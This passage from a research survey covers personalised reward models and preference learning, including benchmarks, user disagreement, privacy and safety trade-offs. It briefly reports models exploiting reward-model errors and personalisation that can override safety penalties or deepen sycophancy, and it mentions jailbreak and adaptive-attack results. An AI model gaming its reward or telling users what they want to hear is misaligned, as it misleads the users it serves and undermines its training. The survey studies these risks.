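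Some retests put the older methods at a disadvantage. In *PerSPL* (2026), most methods use features from a recent reward model, but VPL and PAL run on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, the small language models in their released code. A low score for either may reflect the language model more than the method. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) avoids this by giving several methods the same embeddings and about 2.8 million trainable parameters. Each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts, and the researchers scored its choice by word overlap with a reference text. VPL did better than PAL and two other methods that weight shared reward features, but the paper's own ranker matched VPL using only a profile of the user's content and no preference labels.

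### When a text description is enough

In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, SynthesizeMe beat VPL on Chatbot Arena with the 8B model but lost to it on PRISM. With a 70B judge on Chatbot Arena, adding only the user's past choices raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, while adding only the persona lowered it to 53.7%. Personas helped the 8B judge more after the researchers used the larger model to improve the instructions for writing them.

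Writing a good description of a person is hard because there are many valid ways to summarise them. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) contrasts this with predicting someone's next purchase, which can be checked against what they actually buy.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, score each summary by how well it predicts the user's choices. For a summary z, the score is

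log σ( r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z) )

A summary's score is the logarithm of the probability that a reward model, given the summary, assigns to the response the user chose. Suppose one summary records that the user asked about a vet, and another that the user would rather talk about cats than dogs. If the reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 50% with the first summary and 90% with the second, the summaries score −0.69 and −0.11. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries like the second more likely. The reward model and the summariser are trained alternately, so each adapts to the other.

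Nam and colleagues found that untrained summaries, even from GPT-4, often missed key details, and that putting the full history in the prompt worked less well when the conversation moved to a new topic. They report a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model on new users and topics. When GPT-4o received the trained summaries, its responses beat its default ones in 72% of comparisons.

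A written system prompt can sometimes replace preference training. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) turned 20 preference pairs into such a prompt and compared it with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. Across seven datasets, an AI judge preferred the prompted model's responses about 70% of the time on average. But on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, which covers many kinds of request, the prompt did little better than chance, at 55%, while DPO reached 70%.

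The results also depend on the judge. On the same helpfulness data, the same set-up beat DPO in 58% of comparisons according to one judge and 29% according to another. The datasets cover subject areas rather than individual users, and for code and mathematics the better response is largely the more correct one, so the experiment bears on personal taste only by analogy. It suggests that a written description can replace training when someone's taste fits a few rules, such as "give the answer first", but a taste that changes from task to task is harder to write down.

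### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user needs. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of about five things the answer should cover. Someone with a problem at work, for example, might want advice on talking to their supervisor. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it.

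Five annotators then scored the responses from 1 to 5. The researchers had the model rewrite responses in 156 pairs after the first round and 26 after the second. The ranges below cover the averages for arts, lifestyle and society questions:

| Quality | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the user's needs | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factual | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevant | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
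| Helpful and harmless | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they meet the user's needs, but the rejected ones are also a little worse in every other respect. A reward model can therefore beat chance without any information about the user. A simple classifier that uses only the frequency of words like "the" and "but" reached 61% to 65% accuracy after training on other pairs from the benchmark.

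Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score without information about the user, 74.6%, and scored 98.5% with the user's list in its prompt. The second score shows that the labels follow the lists consistently, although the same model had written the responses from those lists.

Larger models were not reliably better. Among InternLM2 reward models, the 1.8B version averaged 54.4%, the 7B version 70.9% and the 20B version 65.9%.

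The researchers also trained standard and personalised reward models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a written description of each user. These are their average scores on the benchmark:

| Reward model | 3B, without | 3B, with | 8B, without | 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
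| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

VPL beats the standard reward model by about 5 points with the 8B language model but loses by at least 12 with the 3B model. The standard model scores 11 points lower at 8B than at 3B, so VPL's lead at 8B may come more from a poor training run for the standard model than from personalisation. The paper's main results include only the 8B scores without descriptions.

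The benchmark also does not test VPL and PAL as their designers intended. It has one question per user and no earlier choices to learn from, so Ma and colleagues adapted both methods to use a description instead.

Pasting a user's history into the prompt of a general reward model lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of probable needs. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

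To test whether the benchmark scores predicted response quality, they used each of six standard reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to supply the reward for training that language model. An AI judge checked the results against each user's list. The correlation between the benchmark ranking and the ranking by response quality was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but with only six models, even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The smallest InternLM2 model came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests.

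On arts questions, four of the six trained models met fewer of the users' needs than the untrained model did. The researchers had set the penalty for diverging from the reference model to zero, which made it easier for the models to exploit errors in the reward.

### The gain depends on how much users disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. The last column shows how often each user's choices matched the majority's:

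| Dataset | Users | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 6 simulated | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 27% | 81–87% |

The last column shows how often a shared reward model would be right for each user if it reproduced the majority's choices perfectly. This leaves a lot of room for improvement on P-Soups and little on the Reddit summaries. In line with this, personalisation helped most on P-Soups, while nearly all the methods performed alike on Reddit. When users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%.

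People's inconsistency also limits how much personalisation can improve predictions. Suppose someone's choices follow their settled preference 85% of the time. If asked the same question twice, they would give the same answer about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and no reward model could predict more than 85% of their choices. If a shared model already predicts 80%, personalisation can add at most 5 points. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so tests on them leave more room for gains than tests on real people would.

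The theory in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* also predicts that reward models which adapt to users help when people disagree considerably. Its bound on a model's error depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of examples, so a developer can't fully make up for having few annotators by asking each one more questions.

The best method in the tests by Dong and colleagues learned a vector for each user alongside preferences that everyone shared. It was up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each person, but separate models worked better for users with unusual tastes. For example, one simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The standard reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, the best method captured them partly, and a separate model captured them well.

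Training a separate model for each user takes far more labels than most people will give. For new users, reusing the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the standard model. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network to predict choices from a few labelled examples, did much better. With 30 to 300 labels, it approached the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data. Even 30 labels is a lot to ask, since the median Chatbot Arena user in the study by Ryan and colleagues had supplied seven.

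### How personalisation can weaken safety

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, using individual users' preferences. After training on P-Soups and Personal-LLM, it predicted those users' choices better but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. Training on the Reddit annotators' preferences caused little change. This suggests that further training alone did not cause the losses, although the datasets differ in more than the amount of disagreement.

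The experiment measured how well reward models judge, not how chatbots trained on them behave. It also changed the reward model's weights for each user. A method that keeps the reward model fixed and adjusts only a few mixing weights might lose less, but Dong and colleagues did not report the loss for one.

Cai and colleagues warn that their own method does not enforce any safety limits. They suggest either adding a shared safety term during training or using a shared safety model to filter the results. These can lead to different answers. In an invented example, a user who wants harmful content gives a harmful answer a reward of 6 and a refusal a reward of 1:

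| Response | User's reward | Shared safety score | Sum | Passes a safety filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 6 | −4 | 2 | No |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Adding the scores favours the harmful answer, because a strong enough personal preference can outweigh any fixed penalty. A filter removes that answer before the user's preferences count, but it depends entirely on the safety model, which an attacker may be able to fool.

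### How the families compare

In the table below, "no outside comparison" marks families for which no comparison with a standard reward model or DPO by other researchers is known:

| Family | What it infers | Data needed | What is trained | Extra cost at use | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model or DPO | Nothing about the user | Anonymous pairs | Reward model and policy, or policy alone | None | Matches or beats VPL and PAL on real users |
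| User latent (VPL) | A vector for each user | Several labels per user | Encoder and reward network | Encoding past choices | 25-point gain on simulated users who always disagree; none on real users in outside tests |
| User weights (PAL, meta reward modelling) | Mixing weights | Several labels per user | Shared rewards or prototypes, plus weights | Fitting and storing weights | Meta reward modelling gains 0.5 to 1 point on real users in its designers' test |
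| Text persona (SynthesizeMe) | A written description | About 5 to 15 labels per user | Nothing, or a reward model that reads the description | A longer prompt | 8-point gain for an 8B judge; almost none over a standard reward model |
| Hidden groups (EM-DPO, MaxMin) | Likely group membership | Labels linked to annotators | A model per group, and sometimes a shared policy | Storing several policies, or none | EM-DPO nearly halves the largest regret on poll data; no outside comparison |
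| Intent from the prompt (A-IPO) | What this prompt is for | Pairs and labelled intents | Intent module and policy | Search and classification for each prompt | 3 to 10 points from inferred intent; no outside comparison |
| Clarifying questions | The reading a user confirms | Real or simulated conversations | Policy | The user's time | Better images in less time than with an untrained questioner; no outside comparison |
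| Range of scores (DPL) | How much labels vary | Anonymous pairs | Reward model | None | Nearly halves one jailbreak rate; less accurate than standard models in an outside test |
| Stated intent (Intent-FT) | The purpose of a request | Disguised and harmless requests | Policy | Extra text before each answer | Cuts one adaptive attack's success from 90% to 7%; no outside comparison |
| Safety labels (SafeDPO) | Nothing | Pairs with safety labels | Policy | None | Safer than DPO in its designers' test; an outside test also found more refusals |

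These results come from different models, datasets and measures, so the last column can't be used to rank the families. None of these studies tests an intent module, a user latent and a clarifying question on the same prompts. Such a test would show whether inferring intent still helps a model that already has a user latent, and how often that model would need to ask a clarifying question.

The main obstacle is usually getting enough labels from each person, not computing power. Chen and colleagues could run each of their PAL experiments on a single consumer graphics card, typically within two hours. Cai and colleagues found that PAL's stored parameters grow with the number of users, while VPL's stay the same because all users share one encoder. Putting a user's history in the prompt avoids training, but Xie and colleagues note that long histories can exceed the prompt length limit.

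### What a profile can get wrong or reveal

Seven choices may not be enough to tell what someone wants. Ryan and colleagues checked their personas against the sentence or two PRISM participants had written about what they valued in a chatbot. An AI judge found a strong match for 56% of the personas written by the 70B model, but also for about 46% of personas paired with a random participant. Many of the personas were probably general enough to suit almost anyone.

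A specific but wrong persona can distort every later answer, while a vague one does little harm. Guesses based on group membership are also less reliable than evidence about the person. On PRISM, participants' past choices raised the 70B judge's accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%, but their demographic details did not improve its predictions. The same concern applies when A-IPO tries to infer someone's religion from a name.

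Gârbacea (2026) warns in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that apparently harmless choices about style and content can also reveal political views, health conditions or sexual orientation that a user never meant to disclose. Removing names does not solve this, because a model may still memorise and repeat what it learned from someone's feedback.

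Federated learning partly protects privacy by keeping people's data on their own devices and sharing only model updates. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to this setting. This reduces the raw data a developer collects, but whoever holds the resulting user vector still has a description of the person. Users can read and correct a text profile, but anyone who steals it can also read it.

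Personalisation may also reinforce what a user already thinks. Suppose that 60% of the time a user prefers an answer that agrees with them over one that doesn't, and that the model initially agrees in half of its answers. With β = 0.1, the best policy agrees 98% of the time. Ordinary preference training exaggerates the majority's taste in the same way, but personalisation exaggerates the user's own, which the user may not notice.

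Ryan and colleagues expect personalisation to worsen sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Gârbacea adds that people revise their values partly because they encounter disagreement, so a model that never disagrees with them could keep their values from changing. Neither paper measures how personalised language models change people's views over time.

### Personal preferences or shared ones?

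Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences instead of combined ones, because any rule for combining conflicting preferences favours some values over others. Gârbacea cites Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward functions.

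Suppose 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications. A shared model will lean towards directness and disappoint the minority, and the share of users it disappoints grows with the number of such choices. If people also split 60–40 on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are independent, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three. A model built for the majority would then disappoint the other 78% in at least one way.

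Gârbacea claims that personalisation can fix this for minorities without making anything worse for the majority. Dong and colleagues' results support the claimed benefit to minorities for simulated users with unusual tastes. Their safety results count against the claim that the majority loses nothing, unless something prevents the loss of safety. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. The retests on real users' preferences showed no gains near that size, perhaps because adapting to someone's past writing is easier than predicting which of two decent answers they will prefer.

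Critics of personalisation reply that shared standards let people know what to expect and let auditors check it. If a model behaves differently for each of a billion users, a test on one account says little about the others. Gârbacea's answer is to personalise only within limits:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Contested values, sensitive subjects, vulnerable users |
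| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to others |

These categories assume that people should decide matters that mainly affect themselves. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a warm, approving tone, which is a matter of style but may also make a bad plan sound sensible. The limits also have to apply to everyone, so someone must still combine conflicting views about where to set them. Gârbacea proposes public deliberation, with rules that people can challenge. This would make the choice of limits more legitimate, though people would still disagree about it.

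This position is close to that of Shirali and colleagues, who also want common standards for truth and safety. The remaining dispute is mostly about where to draw the line between those standards and users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues read a set of disagreements by hand and found that length came up far more often than whether to comply or refuse, which suggests that many cases are clearly matters of preference. A developer could therefore address a common source of disagreement by letting users choose the length of answers, without inferring anything about their beliefs.
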